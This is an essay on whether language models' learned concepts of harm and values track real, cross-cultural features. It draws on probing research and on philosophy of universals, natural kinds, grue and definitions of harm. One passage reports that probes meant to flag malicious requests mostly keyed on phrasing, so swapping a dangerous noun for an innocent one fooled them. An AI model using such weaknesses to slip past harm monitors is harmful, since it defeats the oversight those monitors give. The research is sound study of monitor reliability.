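# Do Learned Concepts of Harm and Human Values Track Real Features Shared Across Cultures?

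## What does it mean for a learned concept to track a real feature?

Large language models learn from very large collections of human writing, at first by predicting the next word. Even without being given a definition of harm, a trained model can distinguish descriptions of injuries and threats from descriptions of ordinary life, and researchers can often find a pattern in the numbers inside the model that separates the two. In this loose sense, the model has learned a concept of harm. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists similar patterns for honesty, deception and political leaning.

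It is harder to say what the concept represents. Particular people wrote the training text and supplied the labels and ratings that developers later used to adjust the model. The concept may track something that harmful events have in common no matter who classifies them, or it may track a grouping that suited the writers and labellers. Philosophers have a similar but much older dispute over whether things that share a name also share a universal (a single feature present in many separate things) or whether, as nominalists hold, there are only particular things and people's ways of grouping them.

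A concept tracks a feature when its application depends on that feature and would change if the feature did. The second condition matters most because something can predict a feature without tracking it. In a temperate country, for example, the calendar predicts the temperature fairly well but does not track it, because a freak heatwave would change a thermometer reading but not the date.

### Words, concepts and what they apply to

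The English word "harm" is a sound or a string of letters, and Rodd (2026), in *Word Meaning*, keeps that form apart from the knowledge that speakers attach to it. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, draws a further line within the mind. He reserves "concept" for the mental representation with which a thinker refers to things and sorts them, and uses "conception" for the information stored along with it, such as typical examples, rules of thumb and feelings. (Shea's concepts are elements of deliberate conscious thought. Whether language models have any in that demanding sense is a separate question.)

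A concept of harm relates to two things outside the mind, the set of all events that are in fact harms and the feature, if one exists, that those events share. The set and the feature are different, though easily confused. In a standard philosophical example, the animals with hearts are the same animals as those with kidneys, but having a heart is a different feature from having kidneys. Likewise, two concepts of harm could agree on every example anyone has checked and still track different features.

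Shea also points out that "pick out" is ambiguous. It can mean that a person uses a concept to sort things, perhaps wrongly, or that the concept refers to those things. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in a muscle is mistaken, but their concept still refers to inflammation of the joints. Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and both referred to Venus. So a difference in how two groups sort cases, or in what they believe about them, does not by itself show that their concepts refer to different features. Whether moral words work the way "arthritis" does is disputed.

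### Five cases, and a distinction between harm and values

Here are five events. A man breaks a woman's arm. A speaker insults a colleague in front of a crowd. A family buries a relative without the rites the relative's religion requires. A woman puts a curse on her neighbour, who then falls ill. An acquaintance finds a private diary and posts it online.

The broken arm is the least likely to divide populations. People may disagree about whether the man was entitled to break it, for instance as a punishment, but that question concerns justification and doesn't change the fact that the bone is broken. The insult should divide people more, both over how much it counts and over which words are insulting. For example, some groups have reclaimed slurs that were used against them. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that WildGuard, an automated moderation system, flagged every such reclaimed use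 as harmful, and that the systems tested did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

The burial and the curse will probably divide populations most. Judgments about the burial depend on beliefs about whether the dead can be harmed and whether a rite does anything for them. (The mourners may suffer, but that is a separate harm.) Judgments about the curse depend on beliefs about cause and effect. Two people can agree that illness is a harm and still disagree about the curse if only one of them thinks the curse made the neighbour ill. Judgments about the diary depend largely on what a population regards as private and whether it thinks the owner can be harmed by a leak she never discovers. These are guesses based on how the cases are built, not on survey data.

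Harm leaves a victim worse off in some respect. Human values are what people care about, including safety, loyalty, beauty and respect for ancestors. People can be harmed by something they have no attitude toward, as when lead pipes slowly poison a town that has never heard of lead poisoning. They can also object to something that may harm nobody; a burial without rites can offend a whole village even if, as some would argue, it leaves no one worse off. Researchers can therefore check a concept of human values by asking people about their attitudes, but checking a concept of harm requires evidence of what happened to the victim. A model that accurately predicts disapproval has learned something about values, but it has learned about harm only to the extent that disapproval follows harm.

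### How a sentence becomes a list of numbers

A language model splits a text into short pieces, gives each piece a list of numbers, and revises those lists through a series of layers so that each one reflects the surrounding text. The resulting lists are the learned representation of the input. Real models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per list, but the example below uses two, with invented values, to show the idea.

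| Sentence | List of numbers | Score along the direction (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| He broke her arm | (4, 3) | 5.0 |
| He insulted her before the crowd | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| He poured her some tea | (1, −1) | 0.2 |
| He painted the fence | (−1, 1) | −0.2 |

Each sentence is a point on graph paper. A direction is a line across the paper, here one that runs 0.8 to the right for every 0.6 up. A sentence's position along the line is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second, so the broken arm is at 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.0. These positions put the four sentences in what looks like order of harmfulness. Adding a cut-off at 2 turns the line into a probe, a simple classifier that labels the top two sentences harmful and the bottom two harmless.

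To find the direction, researchers run labelled sentences through the model without changing it and search for the line and cut-off that best reproduce the labels. They then test this classifier on sentences held back from the search. They usually keep the classifier simple because a more complex one may infer features that the model itself does not use, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes.

Directions can also capture relations between words. In some early models, the difference between the lists of numbers for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman". But not every feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues cite work in which the days of the week are arranged in a circle, so failing to find a direction for a feature does not show that a model lacks the information.

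Researchers trained a small model only on records of moves in the board game Othello, then tried to read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. Simple probes for "black" and "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, reached 99%. Only the labels for the pieces had changed. A weak probe for one population's category of harm might therefore mean that the model lacks that information, or that it organises the information by different categories.

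### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that the numbers contain something that correlates with the labels, but not what it is. Klein (2026) illustrates this in *Decodability Is Not Validity* with two scores. Klein's argument is general; harm and anger are used here as an example. Let T be 1 if an event is harmful and 0 if not, and let N be 1 if the wording is angry and 0 if it is calm. One score is T, and the other is a mixed score, T + 0.5N. The mixed score is 1 or 1.5 for harmful events and 0 or 0.5 for harmless ones, so a cut-off of 0.75 sorts every case correctly with either score. Both therefore have the same test accuracy, but rewriting an angry sentence calmly changes only the mixed score.

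Klein then showed that this happens in practice with probes trained on restaurant reviews. The probes were meant to detect whether a review praised or criticized the service, but in the training data, opinions of the food and the service matched 90% of the time. In one of the two models tested, rewriting only what a review said about the food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, across the probes whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the best. Training on reviews in which food and service varied independently removed much of the effect.

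The evidence on harm is even less reassuring. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones, and the probes scored above 98% on familiar data. The team then had a language model replace the dangerous content with something innocent while keeping the form of the request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classed only 8% to 37% of the new requests as benign. When the team reworded the same innocent requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which suggests the probes had largely learned how malicious requests were phrased. This counts against those probes and the datasets behind them, but the models may well contain a better representation of harm that this training did not find. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a partial safeguard: train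 a second probe on a control task with arbitrary labels and see how much better the real one does. This guards against a probe that merely memorises, but it would not have revealed that these probes relied on phrasing.

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer about 74% of the time on trials where the model had given a wrong one, so the information was in the model but had not reached the output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) disabled internal components of one of Google's models to see which ones its answers depended on. Disabling components that mattered both to a truth probe and to the model flipped the output up to 27% of the time, compared with 6% for an equally large group that mattered only to the probe.

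Fred Dretske and others argued that a system can represent the world only if it carries information about it, an idea that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies to the Othello model. But something can carry information about a feature without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that a map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the printing works, though nobody would say it represents the ink. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and leaves open whether all are necessary. A probe score is direct evidence only about whether the state carries the information.

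### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of learned values often slide between four claims:

1. Readability: a researcher can read the concept off one model.
2. Model agreement: separately trained models apply the concept to the same cases.
3. Human agreement: different populations apply it to the same cases.
4. Tracking: the concept's application depends on a real feature of those cases.

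They rise in strength in the sense that each is harder to establish than the one before. None of them guarantees the next.

A concept can be easy to read out of every model even when the models disagree about what it covers. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave seven automated systems more than 1.3 million constructed sentences about 125 social groups. Every system returned a score for hatefulness, so each had a usable concept of some kind. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's moderation service to 0.943 on Mistral's. Yet OpenAI's service scored hateful sentences about Christians higher than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 did, so the systems differed in more than overall strictness. These scores are outputs of systems from around 2024, not readings of their internal numbers, but they are enough to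 show that such a concept can differ between systems.

Models can agree with each other even when people do not. If every model learned from writers who think the dead are beyond harm, all of them might give the burial a low score for harm, but a population that believes the unburied suffer would reject that score. Models can also converge for reasons other than being right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models answering multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

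People can agree on a concept that doesn't track anything real. For many centuries, physicians in the Greek, Islamic and Latin Christian worlds explained illness as an imbalance of four bodily humours. They agreed across languages and religions, even though no such balance existed. Neighbouring peoples who all attribute an illness to a curse may also be agreeing on a cause that doesn't exist.

As in the arthritis example, a concept can refer to a real condition even when many of its users misapply it. So neither disagreement nor agreement between populations is enough to show whether a concept tracks a real feature.

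### Four possible answers

A model's concept of harm might depend on a feature that exists regardless of who is classifying, such as damage to a body. In that case, the model's classification of a broken arm would change if the arm were uninjured, but not if onlookers had different opinions.

A feature can also be response-dependent, meaning that it consists in a tendency to produce a certain response in certain subjects. Some philosophers hold that to be red is to tend to look red to ordinary viewers in ordinary light. The humiliation in a public insult is plausibly another example. People can be wrong about such a property, as when someone misjudges whether a joke is funny, but it may differ between populations whose members respond differently.

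Harm might also, in some cases, be an institutional category, one that exists because a society's rules create it. The usual example of such a category is being married. Institutional categories are not arbitrary, and they can support prediction. For example, married and unmarried men differ in life expectancy in many societies. It seems that a burial is improper because of a society's rules, and that a diary is private partly because of them.

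A learned concept may be an artefact of shared training data, a pattern that many models have because they learned from much the same text rather than because it tracks a real feature. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping text, similar tuning by human raters and similar design as possible causes. These correlations probably overstate the influence of shared training, since an event that surprises every sensible forecaster makes them all wrong in the same direction, whatever they have read.

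The answer need not be the same for all five cases. Bodily damage could be a feature of the world, humiliation a matter of how people respond, and improper burial a matter of rules, even if one direction in a model scored all of them as harm. That direction would be easy to find and useful for prediction, but it would not track any single feature.

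## Are shared features real, or only names for groups of things?

Two women in different towns each break an arm. The injuries have no part in common, yet both are fractures, and a doctor would call them the same injury. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what makes such things the same, a question they call the problem of universals. Realists say that the two arms share a universal, and nominalists say that they do not. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nominalism in Metaphysics* notes that "nominalism" can also mean the rejection of abstract objects such as numbers. That is a separate view.)

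The traditional argument for universals starts from the word "same". If the two injuries are the same in some respect, then something about them is identical. The women, the bones and the towns all differ, so both injuries must have some further thing in common, the universal. In *Universals*, Armstrong (1989) accepts universals but gives up this argument, because people also use "same" loosely. Two visitors on opposite sides of an enclosure see the same elephant, although one sees its head and the other its back. Two fractures might also be the same in a loose sense, because they belong to one group or resemble each other, with nothing identical in both.

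The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought the sameness needs no explanation beyond the fact that one arm is broken and so is the other. Armstrong nicknamed this "ostrich nominalism". Most other views offer some explanation.

### The main answers

Plato held that features exist apart from the things that have them. In his view, a fair act is fair because of its relation to the Form of justice, which is not an act and has no location. In one dialogue he suggests that there are Forms of justice, beauty and goodness but none of hair, mud or dirt. Critics ask how anyone could know about something that is outside space and time and has no effect on anything. Aristotle avoided this problem by locating features in things. He thought that what makes a tree an oak is in the tree, so people can learn about it by studying oaks.

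Armstrong also located universals in things, and held that each universal is wholly present in everything that has it. If two stones have the same mass, that mass is a single universal present in both. But he accepted far fewer universals than there are words, only those needed to explain how things resemble each other and what they can cause. He therefore recognized no universal of being golden, being wooden, or being owned by Fred. He thought that science has to discover which universals exist, and that knowing a language is not enough to identify them.

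Class nominalists say that to be a fracture is simply to belong to the class of fractures. One objection is that there are too many classes. Armstrong points out that the Sydney Opera House, the square root of 2 and the city of Berlin form a class, though they are not things of one type. Another objection is that there are too few classes, because having a heart and having kidneys are different properties, but the animals with hearts and the animals with kidneys are the same class. A class nominalist can answer the second objection by including merely possible animals, some of which have hearts but no kidneys. To answer the first, they need a way to tell which classes group things of one type.

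Conceptualists hold that general features come from the mind, so things count as fractures because they fit people's concept of a fracture. Predicate nominalists hold that things count as fractures because the word "fracture" applies to them. Armstrong objects that there are types of thing for which nobody yet has a word or a concept. Lead, for example, poisoned people before anyone had a concept of lead poisoning. A conceptualist can appeal to concepts that people would form if they knew more, but then has to say what about the victims would make them fit the concept.

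Resemblance nominalists say that fractures form a group because they resemble each other, and that this resemblance is an objective fact with no deeper explanation. Trope theorists accept that each broken arm has a property of being broken, but hold that this property, or trope, belongs to that arm alone. The two women's arms then have two distinct tropes, and trope theorists still have to explain what groups these together. They usually answer that the tropes resemble each other. Armstrong considered this the most plausible form of nominalism.

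### Russell's regress

Bertrand Russell published the best-known objection to resemblance nominalism in 1912. Suppose a patch is white because it resembles some chosen white patch. Many pairs of white things resemble each other in this way, so resemblance looks like a universal, a feature that many pairs share. The nominalist can reply that each pair has its own separate resemblance. But those resemblances are themselves alike, so grouping them requires further resemblances, and so on without end. Russell concluded that nominalists must accept resemblance as a universal, and that once they accept one universal, they have no reason to reject whiteness as another.

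Armstrong once endorsed this argument but later rejected it for two reasons. One is that every theory relies on some basic relation and so faces the same regress. A realist says that an arm "instantiates" a universal, but many things instantiate universals, so instantiation seems to be something they share too. If the regress defeats resemblance nominalism, it also defeats realism.

The other reason is that resemblance adds nothing to the things that resemble each other. If two people are each 180 cm tall, they must be equally tall. Likewise, two white patches with the natures they have must resemble each other, and there is no additional fact to explain. The regress is then as harmless as the series "snow is white", "it is true that snow is white", "it is true that it is true that snow is white". This reply seems to work, but it requires the nominalist to take the natures of things as given,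 along with the rules that resemblance follows.

A different objection, from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, matters more for harm. Things can resemble each other in pairs without all sharing a feature. For example, one event could be painful and public, a second public and illegal, and a third illegal and painful. Any two are alike in some way, but none of these features belongs to all three. Resemblance nominalists can answer this with a more complicated relation, in which things resemble one another as a group and do not resemble certain outsiders in the same way. Still, if people judged harmful events to be similar by comparing them two at a time, their judgments alone would not show that all the events share a feature.

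### Lewis on natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, was not persuaded that shared features require universals, but he asked what else universals might be useful for. He used "property" for any class of things, including merely possible things, so the property of being a donkey is the class of all actual and possible donkeys. On this usage there are far more properties than any language could name. Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or a pea and a planet, share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others. Counting shared properties therefore can't show how alike two things are, and almost none of these properties affect what a thing can cause.

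Lewis's remedy was to single out a small minority of properties as natural. Sharing these properties makes things resemble each other, and the properties affect what things can do. A believer in universals can say that a property is perfectly natural when its members are exactly the things that share a single universal. A nominalist can instead take it as a basic fact that some classes are natural and most are not, or define natural properties in terms of basic facts about resemblance. Lewis did not choose between these options. He required only that the difference between natural and unnatural properties be objective, and preferably a matter of degree.

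Degrees matter because few everyday properties could be perfectly natural. There may be no single universal of being metallic, for instance, but a close-knit family of universals could still make being metallic fairly natural. Lewis later proposed that one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and simpler definition in perfectly natural terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes Theodore Sider's influential objection that many of the properties people care about would need infinitely long definitions in such terms, so they would all come out equally natural. Harm is probably one of these properties. The objection is a problem for Lewis's measure, but it doesn't show that the properties really are equally natural.

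### Goodman's grue

Goodman's best-known example shows why it matters which properties are natural. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But emeralds not examined before 2030 should be green on the first claim and blue on the second. Neither claim requires any emerald to change colour. Everyone expects those emeralds to be green, and Goodman's puzzle is what justifies that expectation.

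Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not disqualify the word, because which definitions need a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and otherwise green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which they would define as "grue if examined before 2030 and otherwise bleen".

On Lewis's theory, the answer doesn't depend on which words come first. Green things resemble each other in colour, whereas grue things are a mixture of green ones and blue ones, so people with the other vocabulary would be grouping things badly however natural it felt to them. But philosophers have not agreed on exactly how naturalness makes a prediction reasonable, and jade shows one difficulty. In the nineteenth century, the mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that people had been using the word for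 two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jade is therefore a less natural grouping than turquoise. Yet before the discovery, it seems that people had just as much reason to generalise about one as about the other. Whether a prediction is reasonable therefore appears to depend partly on how unified a grouping looks, even when the grouping is less unified than it looks.

### A grue-like concept of harm

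The same construction works for harm. An event is a "grarm" if someone labels it before 2030 and it is harmful, or if nobody labels it before 2030 and it is harmless. A less contrived rival is "noticed harm", which covers only the harms that victims find out about. Suppose that the events labelled so far include no unnoticed harms, and that posting a private diary online harms its owner even if she never finds out. The concepts then compare as follows.

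| Event | Labelled before 2030? | Harm | Grarm | Noticed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man breaks a woman's arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A woman pours a friend some tea | Yes | No | No | No |
| Another man breaks another woman's arm | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another woman pours another friend some tea | No | No | Yes | No |
| A diary is online and its owner never finds out | No | Yes | No | No |

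All three concepts fit every existing label. Collecting more labels before 2030 would not rule out grarm, because its definition guarantees that it will fit those too. The case against grarm has to be that its members, such as broken arms from one period and cups of tea from another, have so little in common. A model is unlikely to learn grarm anyway, because a description of an event doesn't normally show whether anyone has labelled it.

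Noticed harm is the more serious rival. It is nearly as simple as harm, and its cases resemble each other at least as closely, so naturalness gives us little reason to prefer either concept. Labels for secret harms would immediately distinguish the two. But if labellers from different populations disagreed about the diary, we could learn from their labels which concept each population was using, but not which was better.

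Probes do learn competing concepts of this kind. In the data Wang and colleagues used to train their probes, "phrased like a malicious request" fitted the labels about as well as "malicious".

### Natural kinds

Things that share a natural property are alike in one respect, but knowing that something belongs to a natural kind lets you predict many other things about it. Knowing that something is a dog, for example, tells you a great deal about it. Philosophers since John Stuart Mill have mostly denied that white things form a kind, because they have nothing important in common except their colour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of round, green things, which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. Knowing that something belongs to this group tells you nothing more about it.

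Quine linked kinds to similarity and to prediction. People who have seen many green emeralds expect the next one to be green because green things seem alike to them, and such expectations succeed when the likeness is real. He regarded similarity and kind as versions of one notion. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) note in *Conceptual spaces* that he never found a satisfying analysis of either. He also held that categories that served our ancestors may be of no use to a mature science, so a strong sense that things belong together is open to correction.

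Richard Boyd, another American philosopher, argued that many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism produces them. Measles, for example, usually causes fever, a cough and a rash, though a patient with a weakened immune system can have it without the rash. No one sign is essential, but a doctor who sees some of them can predict the rest because the same virus causes them. If the signs had merely happened to coincide in past patients, there would be no reason to expect them to coincide in the next one. Grarm is not a kind of this sort, because no mechanism connects an event's being unlabelled with its being harmless, but it is harder to say whether harm is.

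Boyd's account allows for many kinds. John Dupré and other pluralists think the world contains more kinds than human classifications can capture, and that different communities may find different ones useful. If they are right, two populations could sort the same events differently, each by real similarities.

### Does naturalness reflect human interests?

Some philosophers reject the idea of natural properties. They think people who rank green above grue are mistaking their own purposes for a feature of the world. Goodman answered his own puzzle in a similar way, by pointing out that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue". Defenders of naturalness instead hold that green would have been more natural than grue even if people had had very different interests, or if intelligent life had never existed.

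A plant is a weed because gardeners do not want it where it is, so the list of weeds would change if their tastes did. Harm also involves interests, since what harms someone is bad for them, but those interests are the victim's. Lead damages a child's brain whether or not the people classifying the event care about the child. So involving interests does not by itself make harm a category like weeds.

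Shamik Dasgupta argues against the idea that natural properties deserve special attention. He invents a feature called "graturalness", which grue has to a greater degree than green, and asks why anyone should care more about naturalness. If a defender answers that natural properties make for similarity, Dasgupta replies that gratural ones make for "grimilarity" and repeats the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether any claim about what is worth knowing for its own sake could satisfy his demand for an explanation. His argument is about why naturalness should matter to us, and naturalness could be objective even if that question had no answer.

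Lewis defended perfectly natural properties mainly because they helped explain other things, including laws of nature, causation and reference. In *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, Eddon and Meacham propose ways to modify his accounts of these things so that they no longer need such properties. If the modifications succeed, they remove much of Lewis's reason for believing in perfectly natural properties, although green things might still resemble each other more than grue things do.

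If all groupings come from human interests, we still have to explain why some work much better than others. A town that groups leaded water with clean water will have sick children, whatever its purpose in doing so. Interests can explain why people ask whether water is safe to drink, but not why one way of sorting it gives the right answer. The interest-based view is much stronger for categories like "weed", whose members are united only by the purpose of the classification.

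### Is ease of learning the same as naturalness?

Anthony Quinton, a British philosopher who took natural classes as basic, proposed a practical test for them. If a child who has been shown a range of blue things can then pick out new ones fairly easily, the class of blue things is natural. Armstrong agreed that inquiry has to start with the groupings people find easy. But he thought scientists then had to find out which classes really are natural, and that these might differ from the ones the child picks out easily.

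The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors made the link to psychology much closer. He represents concepts as regions in a space where similar things are close together. The space for colours, for example, has dimensions for hue, saturation and brightness. In his account, a natural concept must be a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green meets this condition. Testing grue requires another dimension, for the date of examination. A green stone examined in 2029 and a blue stone examined in 2040 are both grue. A stone of almost the same green as the first, examined in 2031, lies between them but is not grue, so grue is not convex.

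Scholz and Vosgerau argue that Gärdenfors's theory describes which concepts are economical for a mind, and that calling them natural is a mistake. Their main objection is that the theory cannot distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones such as unicorns, a category people can easily learn. They also raise the worry, which Gärdenfors had considered, that someone could make a favourite property convex by choosing a suitable space. He replied that people cannot choose the space freely, because their concepts adapt as they deal more or less successfully with the world. Scholz and Vosgerau think this explains why the concepts work but does not show that they match real divisions. Lewis had already dismissed any theory on which human psychology makes some properties more natural than others.

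The objection is especially strong for probes. A probe defined by a direction and a cut-off always marks out a convex region, because if two points score above the cut-off, so does every point between them. Any concept that such a probe detects therefore passes Gärdenfors's test within the model's space, including "phrased like a malicious request".

Ease of learning can still be evidence of naturalness. Creatures that found it easy to group poisonous berries with safe ones would have left few descendants, so where mistakes threatened survival, the groupings people find easy are probably close to right. This argument supports an easily learned concept of bodily injury better than one of improper burial, because mistakes about burial were less likely to threaten survival.

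### Objective similarity without universals

A realist could accept universals of mass and electric charge and still deny that there is one of harm. Armstrong believed in universals but thought that most words do not stand for one. According to Lewis, Armstrong agreed that a sentence such as "Humility is a virtue" does not straightforwardly refer to a universal. Lewis says something similar about pain. In his view, everyone in pain shares the feature of being in some state that plays the role of pain, but presumably it isn't the same state in every case.

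Nominalists can hold that harmful events are objectively alike. Resemblance nominalists and many trope theorists believe in objective resemblance, and Quinton treated natural classes as a basic feature of the world. Those who would call harm merely a convenient category are mostly conceptualists, predicate nominalists and people who trace naturalness to human interests. They disagree with the other nominalists about whether the similarities between things depend on the people classifying them, and one can take a side on that without deciding whether universals exist.

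The answer is also probably a matter of degree. Harm could be far more natural than grarm and far less natural than mass. To find out whether a model's concept of harm is more than a convenient grouping, one would have to check whether the cases it covers share anything besides the label, such as similar causes or effects on victims.

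## Is harm one thing?

Without some idea of what harm is, it is hard to check whether harmful events share anything besides the label. Most philosophers who have tried to define harm start from the thought that it makes someone's life go worse. They disagree about what that life has to be worse than, and whether the definition needs a comparison at all.

### The main definitions

Four definitions account for most of the debate:

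- Counterfactual: an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened.
- Temporal: an event harms someone if it makes them worse off than they were before.
- Bad state: an event harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain or disability, whatever the alternatives were.
- Interests: an event harms someone if it sets back their interests, meaning the things they have a stake in, such as health, property and reputation.

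Elizabeth Harman and Seana Shiffrin both defend bad-state accounts. On Shiffrin's, a state is bad for someone when it clashes severely with their will. The interests account comes from Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law. It still needs a standard for what counts as a setback to someone's interests. In *Harm*, Rabenberg (2015) classifies Feinberg's view as a version of the counterfactual account. Three cases show how these accounts differ.

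| Account | A second killer was waiting | Someone keeps a present they had meant to give | A child could not have existed without the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | No harm | Harm | No harm |
| Temporal | Harm, if death leaves a person worse off | No harm | No harm |
| Bad state | Harm if the victim suffers, doubtful if not | No harm | Harm |
| Interests, judged counterfactually | No harm | Harm, if the recipient had a stake in the present | No harm |

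If a gunman shoots a man whom another gunman was about to shoot anyway, the victim would have been no better off without the first shot, so on the counterfactual account it did not harm him. Johansson and Risberg give a milder example in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*. The Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. The attack left Batman better off than he would otherwise have been, yet it surely harmed him. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) criticises Daniel Immerman's proposal to compare the victim's situation with the one in which the attacker did nothing to him. The proposal gives the right answer about the tear gas but apparently not about the gunmen, because the second would have fired if the first had done nothing.

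In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs as a present for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible, since failing to benefit someone is not the same as harming them. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, accepts the implication. He argues that the Joker harms Robin by depriving him of the clubs, and does so only by changing Batman's mind. If the Joker's interference harms Robin, then so does Batman's change of mind, though only slightly. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are more likely to call an act harmful when they think it wrong, and Batman has done nothing wrong.

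In an example from Gardner (2014), Barbara chooses to have a child with poor health. Her son Billy has a life worth living, and he would not have existed without her choice. He is therefore no worse off than he would otherwise have been, and he was never better off before. Only the bad-state account clearly implies that Barbara harmed him. Johansson and Risberg think it may be reasonable to suspend judgment about such cases, because the same act caused both Billy's poor health and his existence.

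The accounts that do better on these cases fail on others. Suppose a mother drugs her son while he is recovering from a long illness, so that he stays exactly as ill as he was. She has harmed him, but he is no worse off than before. A painless killing seems to be a grave harm, but it need not put the victim in a state that is bad in itself. Rabenberg adds the case of a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence. The injury is a harm, but average intelligence is hardly a bad state to be in. He also argues against Shiffrin that mice can be harmed even if they have no will. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the temporal account against its supposed counterexamples but still thinks it needs supplementing, and proposes a hybrid.

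In another counterexample to the counterfactual account, Robin is in pain, and an omniscient being therefore believes that he is. If the being had lacked that belief, it would have been because Robin felt no pain, so Robin would have been better off. The account then implies that the belief harms him. Johansson and Risberg object that the belief only indicates the harm. A definition of harm has to exclude such indicators, just as researchers have to exclude angry wording when they use a probe to test for a learned concept of harm.

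### Bradley's case for abandoning the concept

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), Bradley set out seven tests for an account of harm. As Rabenberg lists them, an account should fit the clear cases, explain what all harms have in common, and apply to different sorts of beings. It should not assume that harming is wrong or rely on a particular theory of well-being. It should also explain why harm matters, both in people's decisions about their own lives and in morality. Bradley concluded that no account passes, and that harm should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He thought people still have reasons to avoid breaking each other's arms, but that moral theories should state those reasons without the concept of harm.

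Hanna defends the counterfactual account by arguing that pre-emption is not obviously fatal to it, because an event can be harmful in one respect without being harmful overall. This helps with a painful operation that saves a life, but Johansson and Risberg point out that Batman would not have been better off in any respect without the tear gas. In *Harm* (2017), De Villiers-Botha also argues that Hanna's defence fails.

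Johansson and Risberg reply that to harm someone is simply to affect their well-being adversely. The tear gas affects Batman's well-being adversely, whatever the Joker would have done instead. The gift of golf clubs does not affect Robin's adversely, even if he would otherwise have received a slightly better set. They deny that the definition is circular, because an ill-advised revision can affect a poem adversely, although nobody can harm a poem. They admit that the definition is less informative than its rivals.

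The definition gives harm a common core, but applying it still depends heavily on a theory of well-being. If well-being consists only in pleasure and the absence of pain, posting a woman's diary without her ever finding out does not harm her. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, posting the diary probably does harm her. Any definition that stays neutral between theories of well-being, as Bradley requires, cannot settle whether she is harmed.

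Alastair Norcross raises a different doubt. He holds that an act is harmful only relative to some alternative, and that the context of a conversation determines which alternative matters. If so, two speakers could disagree about whether an act was harmful without either being wrong. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary view against him. Johansson and Risberg observe that "harmful" does not depend on the comparison being made in the way "tall" does, since a mosquito bite is still harmful in a conversation about fatal accidents.

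*Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines several reasons for giving up the concept of harm, including the claims that it is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and finds that none makes a good case. Failed definitions also don't by themselves show that a concept is defective. Doctors could recognise measles long before anyone could define it, because its signs occurred together for a reason. If the features of harmful events also occurred together for a reason, the failure of every definition would count less against the concept of harm.

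### Is harm a cluster of features?

When one person attacks another, injury, pain, lost function, distress and retaliation often occur together. Damaged tissue activates nerves that produce pain, pain makes the victim rest the injured part, and the threat of further damage produces fear and anger, which can lead the victim to strike back. Natural selection probably favoured these connections, since animals that ignored their injuries or tolerated attackers would have fared worse. The features don't always occur together. People born unable to feel pain can break a bone without noticing, and someone hit by a falling boulder has nobody to retaliate against. But an observer who sees some of the features can usually predict others, as one would expect of a natural kind.

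The five cases fit this cluster to very different degrees.

| Case | Injury or illness | Pain | Lost function | Distress | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man breaks a woman's arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely |
| A speaker insults a colleague in public | No | No | Not usually | Yes | Likely |
| A family omits the burial rites | No | No | No | Perhaps, among mourners | Possible |
| A neighbour falls ill after a curse | Yes | Often | Often | Yes | Possible, against the woman blamed |
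| A diary is online and its owner never finds out | No | No | No | No | No |

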